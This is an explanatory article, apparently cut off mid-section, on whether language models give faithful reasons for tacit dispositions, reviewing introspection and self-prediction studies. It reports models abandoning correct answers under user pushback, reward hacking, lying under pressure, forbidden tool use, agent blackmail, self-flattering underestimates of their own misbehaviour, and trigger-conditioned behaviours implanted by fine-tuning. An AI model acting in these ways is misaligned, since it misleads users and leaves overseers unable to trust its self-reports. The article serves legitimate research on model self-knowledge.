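# Can language models give the real reasons for their tacit dispositions when challenged?

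## Dispositions, reasons and rationalisations

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, sampling each piece from probabilities that a neural network computes from the text so far. Developers shape its behaviour mainly by training it, first on huge collections of human writing and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Training also leaves a model with tendencies that nobody specified, such as giving way when a user pushes back or favouring whichever option comes first. People who notice such a tendency often ask the model about it, and it readily offers an explanation. Researchers try to establish when these explanations describe what produced the behaviour and when they are plausible stories that the model composed afterwards.

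Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the shortest day, and it correctly answers Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours. The user objects that it must be Mercury, because Mercury is the smallest planet. The model apologises and changes its answer to Mercury. When asked why, it replies that it gave way because the user disagreed. We could interpret this reply in several ways.

- It could be a report of the cause. The objection set off some internal state, the state produced the switch, and a trace of the same state now shapes the explanation.
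- It could be a correct inference from the model's own visible behaviour. The conversation contains a right answer, a poor objection and a reversal, and any reader would draw the same conclusion.
- It could be a general theory of how AI assistants behave. People have written a great deal about chatbots that agree too easily, and a model trained on that writing could produce the sentence without drawing on this conversation at all.
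- It could be an invention, though an invention would more likely take another form. The model might reply, for instance, that it had mixed up the length of the day with the length of the year. Mercury does have the shortest year, so the story hangs together, but no such mix-up need have occurred.

A report, an inference and a general theory can have the same wording, and all of them can be true, so the truth of an explanation is weak evidence of where it came from. A post-hoc rationalisation is a stated reason that the model composes after the behaviour and that does not describe what caused it. The imaginary mix-up is a clear example, and a general theory about chatbots is also a rationalisation when it does not fit the conversation in question.

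### Tacit dispositions

A tacit disposition is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour that is stated neither in its prompt nor by the model. For example, a model has one if it gives way to most objections, on most subjects, without being instructed to. A single reversal about Jupiter is not enough to establish such a tendency.

The word "tacit" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who said that we can know more than we can tell. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) take this to mean that people perform skilled activities without being able to describe them, and draw fine distinctions without being able to say what they base them on.

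The philosopher Martin Davies gave the idea a stricter form in 1990, and Budding (2025) applies it to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* A system has explicit knowledge of a rule when it retrieves the rule from a store, as older rule-based programs do. It merely conforms to a rule when its behaviour matches the rule, whatever happens inside it. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The rule describes a structure inside the system that causes the behaviour, but an observer cannot simply read the rule off the system.

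The fact that behaviour conforms to a rule is not enough to explain it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes an example from W. V. Quine in which two Danish schools teach English by different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, and both grammars fit what every boy says, but each grammar guides only half of them. Similarly, the behaviour of the model that dropped Jupiter fits "defer to the user", "avoid conflict" and "trust the most recent claim", and we cannot tell from the conversation which of these rules, if any, guided it.

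Davies's main requirement, causal systematicity, is meant to distinguish a system that handles similar cases through a shared component from one that has memorised each case separately. It requires that, when a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern, a single component of the system "operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. Altering that component should change the output across the whole group. If the system has memorised each case separately, altering what it stored for one will leave the others unchanged.

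Davies thought that neural networks could not have tacit knowledge, because they encode a word differently in each context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee" would then share no identical pattern that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding answers that language models represent inputs of similar meaning with similar numbers, and that this similarity is enough. Her evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights (the numbers set by training) so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to differently worded prompts about the tower. She calls this evidence preliminary, and it concerns facts about landmarks, which may be stored differently from a habit of giving way.

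Given this requirement, "I tend to defer to users" can be a true statement of cause only if the same mechanism underlies deferring about planets and deferring about tax law. If training produced many separate associations instead, the sentence fairly summarises the behaviour but doesn't give its cause. There is also reason to expect that a model would have trouble accessing a shared mechanism, if one exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies noted that tacit knowledge is inaccessible to the knower's consciousness, uses concepts that the knower has only tacitly, and is isolated from the knower's other beliefs in reasoning. The last point applies to models whether or not they are conscious, since a structure that governs one kind of behaviour need not feed into the processes that write explanations.

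### What "why?" asks

The user's "why?" combines three questions. The first is what caused the model to switch to Mercury. The second is what would justify the switch. No facts about the planets make Mercury the better answer, so nothing does. The third is what the model will do the next time a user objects, which may matter most to someone who plans to rely on the model.

An answer can do well on one of these and badly on the others. "Assistants like me tend to agree with users" may predict the next reversal quite well, even if the model took it directly from articles about chatbots. "Mercury is the smallest planet" fails as a justification but may still be part of the cause, if the objection changed the model's answer partly because it included a reason.

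The reverse case shows that a good justification can misstate the cause of an answer. Suppose the model first answers Mercury, the user objects that the answer is Jupiter, and the model switches, explaining that Jupiter rotates once in under ten hours while Mercury takes about 59 Earth days. If the model would have switched just as readily to Neptune had the user proposed it, then the objection caused the change, and the rotation periods did not. The explanation supports the new answer but is false as an account of why the model switched. A listener will find this hard to notice, because the obvious check is to look up the rotation periods, which are correct.

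Researchers on explanation call this the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it names the factors that caused the behaviour, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called on their field to keep such criteria apart when evaluating explanations, and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Treating it this way suits the Jupiter case, where "You disagreed" might be correct but leave out that the user sounded certain, without which the model would have held firm.

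In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) keeps the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps users do what they are trying to do, such as deciding when to rely on the model. Sun warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can still fail to match the model's decision process and so give users unfounded confidence. Readers can judge plausibility for themselves, but testing faithfulness takes an experiment, typically one that changes the input and reruns the model.

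### Introspection and self-inference

How an explanation is produced is a separate question from whether it is faithful. For language models, the relevant sense of introspection is a report about oneself that depends causally on the internal state it describes. The alternative is to infer one's own states as an observer would. Daryl Bem, a social psychologist, built his self-perception theory on this alternative in the late 1960s and early 1970s, proposing that people learn their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. He argued that if their reports about themselves are no different from an observer's, there is no need to credit people with "a fount of privileged knowledge".

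An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, shows how little introspection can tell people about their own opinions. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had chosen to, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. The experimenters then asked them what they had thought a week earlier. The control group remembered correctly, but those whose opinions had moved said they had held their new opinion all along.

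Self-inference is easy for a language model, since the behaviour in question usually appears a few lines earlier in the same conversation. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, therefore requires more than accuracy. In one of her examples, which is close to the Jupiter case, a model that makes medical diagnoses drifts towards whatever the user suggests, against the clinical evidence. An introspective model would report that the suggestion is influencing it. If further training removed the habit, the report would have to change too. The model would also have to describe itself better than another model could with the same resources and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs, an advantage known as privileged access.

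### The stockings experiment

The modern form of the problem comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson. In what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The further to the right a pair lay, the better it did, and people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly.

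The researchers found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments. The effect may also be a little smaller than the famous ratio. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, cite the percentages Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978: 12, 17, 31 and 40 from left to right, or about 3.3 to one. They also mention a replication with mixed results and another with athletic socks, in which the bias appeared only when people were short of time.

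Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, not by consulting a memory of the process. The knit or sheerness of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, but its place on a table is not. This is the "general theory" reading of the Jupiter reply, applied to people.

Nisbett and Wilson's better evidence for this claim comes from a study by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a long job application in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They then rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. A separate group of observers, who had not read the application, guessed how such details would affect someone. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the participants' reports correlated .94 with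 the real effects, and the observers' guesses correlated .98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the participants' correlation was −.31, and the observers did about as poorly. The participants' reports were accurate when the observers' common-sense guesses were. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard for awareness, under which a correct report counts only if it is more accurate than what an observer could have supplied. Tests for privileged access in language models use the same standard.

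The main criticism of the stockings experiment is that position may not have caused the choices. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people may have examined the stockings from left to right, using a rule such as "if the next is as good as the last, take the next". That rule would produce the right-hand bias even if position itself had no influence, and people who denied that position influenced them would have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers hold off choosing early.

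The criticism weakens the experiment, but it does not show that the shoppers explained their choices correctly. They said that their pair was better and did not mention a left-to-right rule. In a commentary on the review, a philosopher argues that any reason they gave was bound to be wrong, because the four pairs were identical and there was no good reason to find. Introspection might work well when someone does have a reason, but to test that, an experimenter would need to know what the reason is. This is very hard to arrange with people, though researchers can come much closer with language models by training a known disposition into a model and then asking about it.

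*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further than earlier objections. It argues that the sceptics are wrong to test people on the causes of a decision process, because people can introspect only on the process itself. This may defend human introspection as philosophers understand it, but it is less helpful to the user in the Jupiter case, who was asking about the cause.

### What a model can read of its earlier processing

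Engineers can list, at least in outline, what a language model retains of a choice it has made, but nobody can do this for a shopper's brain a few seconds after a choice.

The network processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a set of numbers for it, called activations. In each layer, an attention mechanism lets the computation at a later token use the results for earlier tokens. The software normally keeps those results in memory to avoid recomputing them. If it discards them, running the same weights over the same text reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences.

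So when the model explains its switch to Mercury, it can draw on the text of the conversation, the stored activations (including those from when it abandoned Jupiter), and whatever its weights retain from training about how people and chatbots behave. The text is enough for self-inference and the weights for a general theory, but only the activations could support a report of what went on inside the model during this exchange.

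The model still cannot access everything that happened when it produced earlier tokens. Each layer can use only what the layers below it computed for those tokens, so a result first computed near the top of the stack is available only near the top, where few layers remain to put it into words. The random draw that picks each token leaves no record except the token itself.

Li argues that a model is structurally better placed than any outside explainer, because it has direct access to its own computations and an outsider has only the information it is given. This is correct as a point about architecture. If an engineer presented the whole Jupiter conversation to a different model as its own, the second model would have the same text but would compute its own activations, so nothing it wrote about the switch could be a report of what happened inside the first model.

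But a model with access to its activations may not use them when it explains its dispositions. Training on human writing favours the explanation a person would have written at that point, and training on ratings favours the one raters like. Neither compares the explanation with the activations. A model could still learn to draw on them if doing so improved its predictions or ratings, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will.

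The explanations discussed so far come after the answer, so they can only describe it, accurately or not. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before answering, can be one of the answer's causes, because the network computes the answer with that text in its input. If the model had written "the user seems sure, so I should agree" before it switched to Mercury, that sentence might have helped produce the switch.

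A chain of thought can still mislead. The network may have selected Mercury before it generated the first word of reasoning, in which case the reasoning is a rationalisation even though it comes before the answer. The chain of thought may also omit the factor that determined the answer. And when a model reasons before answering "why did you change your mind?", the new chain of thought may well shape its explanation, but it played no part in the change of mind.

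## Tests of whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

Researchers can check without looking inside the network whether a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour. They measure how often the model does something under each of many conditions, ask it to predict those rates, and compare its predictions with the measured rates.

Researchers usually score the match between a model's predicted and measured rates as a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. It is high when the model predicts higher rates in the conditions where its measured rate is higher, and close to zero when the predictions are unrelated to the measurements. A model that underestimates every rate by 20 points can still score perfectly, so researchers measure the size and direction of the errors separately.

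Asking a model to predict its own behaviour is a useful minimum test of whether it knows the cause, though accurate predictions do not prove that it does. If a model cannot tell when it will give in, there is little reason to think it knows why.

### What to compare a correlation with

A correlation of +0.3, say, means little by itself. It might be low because the model lacks self-knowledge, or because the researchers measured the rates too roughly for anyone to predict them. It might also come from a general theory of chatbots, so the test needs an outside comparison, like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's work. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, use four comparisons:

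- The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, given the sampling error in the measured rates. They estimate it by simulation, and drop a model's results on an evaluation if the ceiling is below about 0.71.
- The generic-subject control is the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If these answers predict the model's behaviour equally well, its answers about itself need not contain any self-knowledge.
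- Other models' answers about themselves serve the same purpose. A description that fits the model just as well when a different model supplies it is not specific to either.
- The average behaviour of other models under each condition shows how much an engineer could predict without consulting the model at all.

### Nine evaluations and twelve model entries

Seven of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy (here, dropping a correct answer when the user objects), reward hacking (here, picking an answer the model believes is wrong because that answer earns more points), lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, and serious misconduct by agents, such as blackmail. The other two use a simulated airline help desk and record how often the model breaks company policy and how often it hands the customer to a human. They tested six small and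 mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model both with and without reasoning and counted these as separate entries, making twelve in total.

The sycophancy evaluation repeats the Jupiter conversation on a large scale. Each condition is one subject from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model answers 20 questions in the subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. If the model gets 15 questions right at first and then abandons 6 of those answers, its sycophancy rate for the subject is 40%.

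Blandfort and Pawar applied this evaluation to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They described the situation for one subject and asked how often the model would change its answer, then how often a capable AI assistant would. Llama answered 0% both times. It answered 0% about itself for every other subject too, so its answers could not show on which subjects it would change its answer more often. Blandfort and Pawar then showed it the exact questions and objections and asked it to predict its reaction to each. These predictions correlated +0.20 with its behaviour. The average rate at which other models gave way predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a correlation of +0.37.

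The averages over all models and evaluations show a similar pattern:

| Information available | The model, about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 for the generic-subject question |
| The model's measured rates under other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 for a different model reading the same record |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 for the generic-subject question; +0.35 for other models' answers about themselves |
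| Other models' measured behaviour | – | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the generic question worked about as well. The +0.53 shows how much of their behaviour the models have in common. It draws on real measurements from the same conditions, so self-descriptions should not be expected to beat it.

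Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the six smaller models' behaviour from their records better than the models themselves did, but it may simply be a better reader. To test whether a model makes better use of its own record than an outsider does, Blandfort and Pawar therefore had the six models read one another's records. The correlation was +0.24 when a model predicted its own behaviour from its own record, and +0.25 when it predicted another model's behaviour from that model's record.

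Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether models' predictions about themselves fitted their own behaviour better than that of other models. Predictions made with the exact items in view correlated +0.27 with the models' own behaviour and +0.25 with the behaviour of other models. This advantage had looked larger on the development data, where it came mainly from the forbidden-tools and knowledge evaluations, but it disappeared from both in the final test. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen expected outcomes before that test and scored the held-out data once. Nine matched the results, one matched in part and three did not.

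Frontier models showed no clear advantage over smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement can't be ruled out. When given the exact items, they scored +0.36 against the smaller models' +0.32, and they did just as well when the question was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that any improvement comes from a better theory of how AI assistants behave.

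### Where there is little to know

A model cannot show self-knowledge on an evaluation where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the predictable variation as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the model-specific share is about 0.56.

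This share is only about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. A null result on these two evaluations is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. The share for sycophancy is in the middle, and the shares for demographic bias and the two airline evaluations are the largest, reaching about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. Even these figures are upper limits, since a model may have a stable quirk that it could never report.

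Some of the evaluations where there was most to know about a model's behaviour are also the hardest to interpret. The airline tests had only seven conditions per model, and the models saw only the start of each conversation they had to predict, so a wrong forecast might reflect the difficulty of foreseeing a long exchange. The bias evaluation is better evidence because each model had 33 comparisons to predict and saw all the relevant material. In this evaluation, models make yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and parole, and the applicant's age, race and gender vary. Self-predictions and generic predictions both scored +0.26, although Blandfort and Pawar had to drop five of the twelve model entries because of noise.

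Self-predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.15 on the bias evaluation and +0.21 on sycophancy after everything the other models' behaviour could predict was removed. This could be a small sign of self-knowledge, but it could also come from a careful reading of the items that picks up something the other models' average misses.

### How the wording changes the answer

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when given a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high score is desirable, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than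 the claims they fixed in advance.

The low rates may come partly from the wording of the question, not only from flattery. "Would you?" tends to prompt a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the generic question prompts an estimate of frequency. In one comparison, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their generic answers.

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether the generic question works only because the description still addresses the model as "you", so that it answers about itself anyway. They rewrote the description in the third person and varied only the subject of the final question. The correlations were then +0.07 for "you" and +0.06 for a typical assistant. The rewrite made both questions poor predictors, with no sign that asking about the model itself worked better.

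If the models knew their tendencies but were denying them, a less threatening question might get them to admit it. Asking which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave raised the correlation to +0.22. Using slang and reassuring them that models do this all the time got useful answers about forbidden tools from Llama 4 Maverick, but not from the other models tested. A survey technique in which respondents report only how many items on a list they would do produced no useful answers.

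More explicit questions sometimes led models to deny the behaviour more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average estimate of its own rate of reward hacking was 75% when the behaviour was described loosely, but zero when the description specified choosing a wrong answer for points. These experiments make it less likely that models are hiding accurate self-knowledge, but they cannot rule it out.

### Training a model to predict itself

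The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asks models about single prompts instead of rates. A typical question gives the model a prompt and asks what the second character of its answer would be, whether it would reply with an even or an odd number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model must reply without a chain of thought. The researchers then run the prompt separately and compare the model's prediction with its actual answer.

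Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested how well it predicted its behaviour on sets of prompts kept out of the training. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement could have come from learning patterns in the examples, so Binder and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. If the examples contained everything useful, a more capable second model should have predicted the first at least as well as the first predicted itself. But Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. The researchers suggest that a model may partly work out its answer to the hypothetical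 prompt and then report the property it was asked about. That would be introspection, because the report would depend on the same internal process as the behaviour.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the advantage could come from differences between the two models. One model may learn a given pattern more easily because of its training data or built-in biases, so it could have the advantage without introspecting. A second experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They fine-tuned a self-predicting model again to change its behaviour, without giving it any new facts about itself, and its predictions shifted to match the new behaviour. Memorised facts about the old behaviour would not explain this shift.

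However, models struggled to predict properties of their long outputs, such as stories, and the trained GPT-4o could not predict even the third word of its own answer. The training also did not help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

### Privileged access without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, claim to find privileged access in models that they had not trained for it. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, which models must do without a chain of thought:

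- predict a particular word near the start of their own answer
- predict how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- identify which of several similar questions led to an answer they had written
- write clues from which a fresh copy of the same model must guess a secret word

Models did better at predicting themselves than other models did at predicting them, with a p-value of 0.021.

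The dilemma task is the closest to a question about dispositions. GPT-5.2 gave probabilities for two possible actions immediately, after step-by-step reasoning, and as a forecast of what it would conclude if it reasoned. The forecast was closer to the reasoned answer than the immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues say that this "definitively shows" that models have access to their long-term behaviour. That claim is too strong, because telling a model that a careful deliberation is coming may by itself produce a more considered answer, and a forecast of what AI models in general would conclude might have been just as close.

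### Why the findings disagree

The most obvious difference is that Binder and colleagues asked what a model would do with one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often it does something across many. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether this matters by repeating Binder and colleagues' kind of training on four newer models. The results indicate that learning to predict a particular response does not teach a model how it tends to behave. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6% (always giving the most common answer would have scored 43.2%), but the correlation between its direct self-reports and its behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. None of the other three models' correlations rose by more than 0.07.

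Their explanation, which they label as interpretation, is that the network computes its response to a prompt while it processes that prompt, so training only has to connect the result to a report. A rate across hundreds of situations is not present in any single computation, so the model could learn it only as a separate fact, much as a person might learn their average heart rate from a doctor. In line with this, when they fine-tuned models on the models' own measured rates, the models learned to predict those rates, but the gains did not spread to most other evaluations. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their new self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before it.

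This explanation is incomplete. A model that sees the exact test items could in principle work out its response to each one, but after the single-prompt training, Llama's correlation on that task rose only from +0.45 to +0.50, and two of the other three models got worse. Perhaps the skill covers only simple properties, such as the second word of an answer, and not whether the model will back down. Binder and colleagues' own models had similar trouble with unfamiliar tasks. Blandfort and Pawar point instead to the difficulty of averaging over random variation between runs. They suggest having the model write out its answer before turning it into a prediction, to test whether it can simulate itself but normally doesn't.

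The models tested on Introspect-Bench had no additional training, so training cannot explain their positive result. But the controls were weaker than those of Binder and colleagues, who gave the rival model thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. Naphade and colleagues compared models without any such training. A model asked to predict the third word of its own answer can begin composing the answer, while a rival can rely only on its own habits of phrasing. This may be privileged access, but only to the next few words. The tasks of recognising a question and writing clues do not require the model to describe its behaviour.

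Blandfort and Pawar noticed a related effect in their development data. When models saw exam questions and predicted how another named model would do on them, their predictions fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question seems to start a model answering it, and this affects the prediction whichever model it is about. The generic question may therefore carry some of the same information as a question about the self, which would help explain why it works as well.

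The difference in task probably matters most. Some models can learn to predict how they will respond to a given text, so a trained model that saw the whole Jupiter exchange might predict its own switch to Mercury. Answering "Do you tend to give way?" requires a different kind of knowledge, about general tendencies, and the evidence that models have it is weak.

### Questionnaires and everyday behaviour

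Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, which may seem closer to ordinary use than evaluations of blackmail and parole decisions. The models could search the web, run code and ask the user questions. A separate model classified each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, including when the agent asked questions and what it did if the user's requirements conflicted. Fourteen of the models then took a multiple-choice questionnaire about how they typically behave.

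The models' answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best at 69.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 34.8%. The models did have distinctive habits to report, since a profile built from half the tasks matched the same model's profile on the other half about 90% of the time.

Random guessing is a low standard, though. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.80 out of 1 between the profiles of different models, so a general idea of how agents behave might account for the whole margin over random guessing. Asking the models the same questions about AI agents in general would help to settle this.

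*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points. Some of this gap may come from comparing a rating scale with how often the models made a given choice. In the largest gap, 47.5 points, the models often described themselves unflatteringly, as more prone to act rashly when upset than their choices showed.

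A general self-description may also be wrong because the tendency depends on the setting. Liu and colleagues tested each tendency in first-person decisions, advice to users and the execution of tasks. Within a setting, profiles from two halves of the scenarios had a correlation of 0.93, but between first-person and task settings the correlation fell to 0.63. A model that truthfully says it is cautious when making decisions in a story may be much less cautious when organising someone's files.

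### Whether another model can use the description

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) examines whether a model's description of itself can lead another model to make the same choices. Ten models wrote self-descriptions, which the researchers put into other models' prompts. Those models then answered 110 two-option questions, such as whether a headline should use a rounded figure or the exact one. A score of 1 would mean that their choices matched the describing model's perfectly. Fresh copies of the describing model scored 0.979 without reading any description, and unrelated models scored about 0.89.

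On average, reading the self-description did not bring other models closer to the model that wrote it. Babu and colleagues tried several wordings and lengths from 100 to 2,000 words, and the upper confidence limit on the average gain stayed below 0.01 whenever the description was in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). Some models moved further away. For example, GLM-4.5-Air's score against DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.886 to 0.831 after it read DeepSeek's self-description.

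The readers could follow a text that specified the choices. Given a list of the author's answers to the same 110 questions, they scored between 0.955 and 0.960. They could also use self-descriptions if the preferences came from explicit instructions. The researchers gave some models a written policy of about 150 words and had them describe themselves while following it. These descriptions raised the readers' scores by 0.185, almost as much as the policy itself (0.198). But those models could refer directly to the policy as they wrote.

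The ordinary self-descriptions may have been true even though they failed, because a description can be true in general terms without determining most particular choices. Descriptions based on the author's recorded choices did no better, even when another model wrote them, so the preferences may be too irregular to summarise in a few hundred words. A self-description can also change the behaviour it describes. When fresh copies of the authors read their own self-descriptions, their match with the original choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918.

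## Dispositions put in by training, so that the right answer is known

When a disposition comes from ordinary training, nobody has a correct description of it to compare with the model's own. Researchers who implant a disposition themselves, through training examples, know what the answer should be. They can also choose a tendency that differs from what general knowledge of AI assistants would predict. For instance, most assistants will say that they prefer safety to risk, so if a model trained to gamble says that it prefers risk, the training must have changed its answer.

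### Gambles, insecure code and a word game

Betley and colleagues developed this design in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that show a behaviour but never describe it, then questioned them in new conversations with none of the examples in view. Three of the behaviours were:

- taking gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward instead of a smaller certain one
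- writing code with security holes
- playing Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a particular word without saying it first or revealing the aim

The models could often describe what they had learned. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on insecure code and can state, "The code I write is insecure." The training examples contained no such sentences for the model to repeat.

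Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments on open models. They asked the gambling model "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and had it rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. They asked the coding model whether its code was vulnerable, and the game-playing model which of ten listed words it wanted the user to say. The gambling model's answers fitted its training every time, and the coding model's did 82% of the time. The game-playing model picked the target word 72% of the time when it was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring". *Introspection Adapters* (2026) nevertheless calls this ability unreliable in models that have not been trained to describe themselves.

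Models have more trouble reporting a conditional behaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained models to gamble when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise, then tested whether the models would report having such a hidden condition. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Google's Gemma 3 12B. The trained model followed the trigger almost perfectly on new examples, but it reported the condition less accurately than both the original model and Betley and colleagues' models. The test only required the model to report whether a trigger existed, which is easier than saying what it is.

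### Reporting how much each attribute counts

A model can answer "risk or safety?" correctly by chance, and the answer reveals little about any particular decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore asked models for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differ on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute. A positive weight means the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means less.

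The character picks the option with the higher score. An option's score is the weighted sum of its attributes, each scaled from 0 at its lowest possible value to 1 at its highest. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the choice, but never the weights.

An invented case with three attributes shows how the calculation works. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area, +100 for ceiling height and +30 for street noise, so he likes small, noisy condos with high ceilings. Condo A is at 0.5 on the range for floor area, 0.8 for ceiling height and 0.25 for street noise, and condo B is at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.75.

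- Score of A: (−60 × 0.5) + (100 × 0.8) + (30 × 0.25) = 57.5
- Score of B: (−60 × 0.2) + (100 × 0.3) + (30 × 0.75) = 40.5

The training example therefore shows Macbeth choosing A.

After training, the model makes new choices for Macbeth, and the researchers work backwards from these to the weights that best account for them. They use logistic regression, which models the probability of choosing A as

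P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃)),

where each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute and each b is a weight to be estimated. In this case the differences are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.5. If the best-fitting values of b are −2, 4 and 1, the exponent is −0.9 and the model should choose A about 71% of the time. Scaling the three values so that the largest is 100 gives −50, +100 and +25.

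In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model to imagine making such a choice and to state only how heavily it weighs each attribute. The results might look like this:

| Attribute | Weight used to make the training examples | Weight recovered from the model's choices | Weight the model reports | Common-sense guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | −50 | +10 | +80 |
| Ceiling height | +100 | +100 | +40 | +50 |
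| Street noise | +30 | +25 | +70 | −70 |

We measure how well the report matches the choices by correlating the reported weights with those recovered from the choices. The recovered weights average 25, and subtracting this mean leaves −75, +75 and 0. The reported weights average 40, which leaves −30, 0 and +30. The products of these pairs add up to 2,250. The squares add up to 11,250 for the recovered weights and 1,800 for the reported ones, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 4,500. The correlation is 2,250 / 4,500 = +0.50. For the common-sense guess, it is −0.19.

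Plunkett and colleagues calculated the correlations across all 500 attributes. The weights recovered from the models' choices correlated .84 (GPT-4o) and .87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the random targets, so the training had worked. The weights the models reported correlated .54 and .50 with the recovered ones. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, before any training on the characters' choices, the answers correlated only .10 and −.01 with the recovered weights, so the trained models were not relying on common sense. The trained models also could not infer the weights from choices they had just made, because they made choices and reported weights in separate conversations.

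A model can score a correlation of about .5 and still make serious mistakes. The model in the invented example scores .50, but it names noise as its main concern when its choices depend mostly on ceiling height. It also reports a slight preference for large condos when its choices favor small ones.

#### Training on accurate reports

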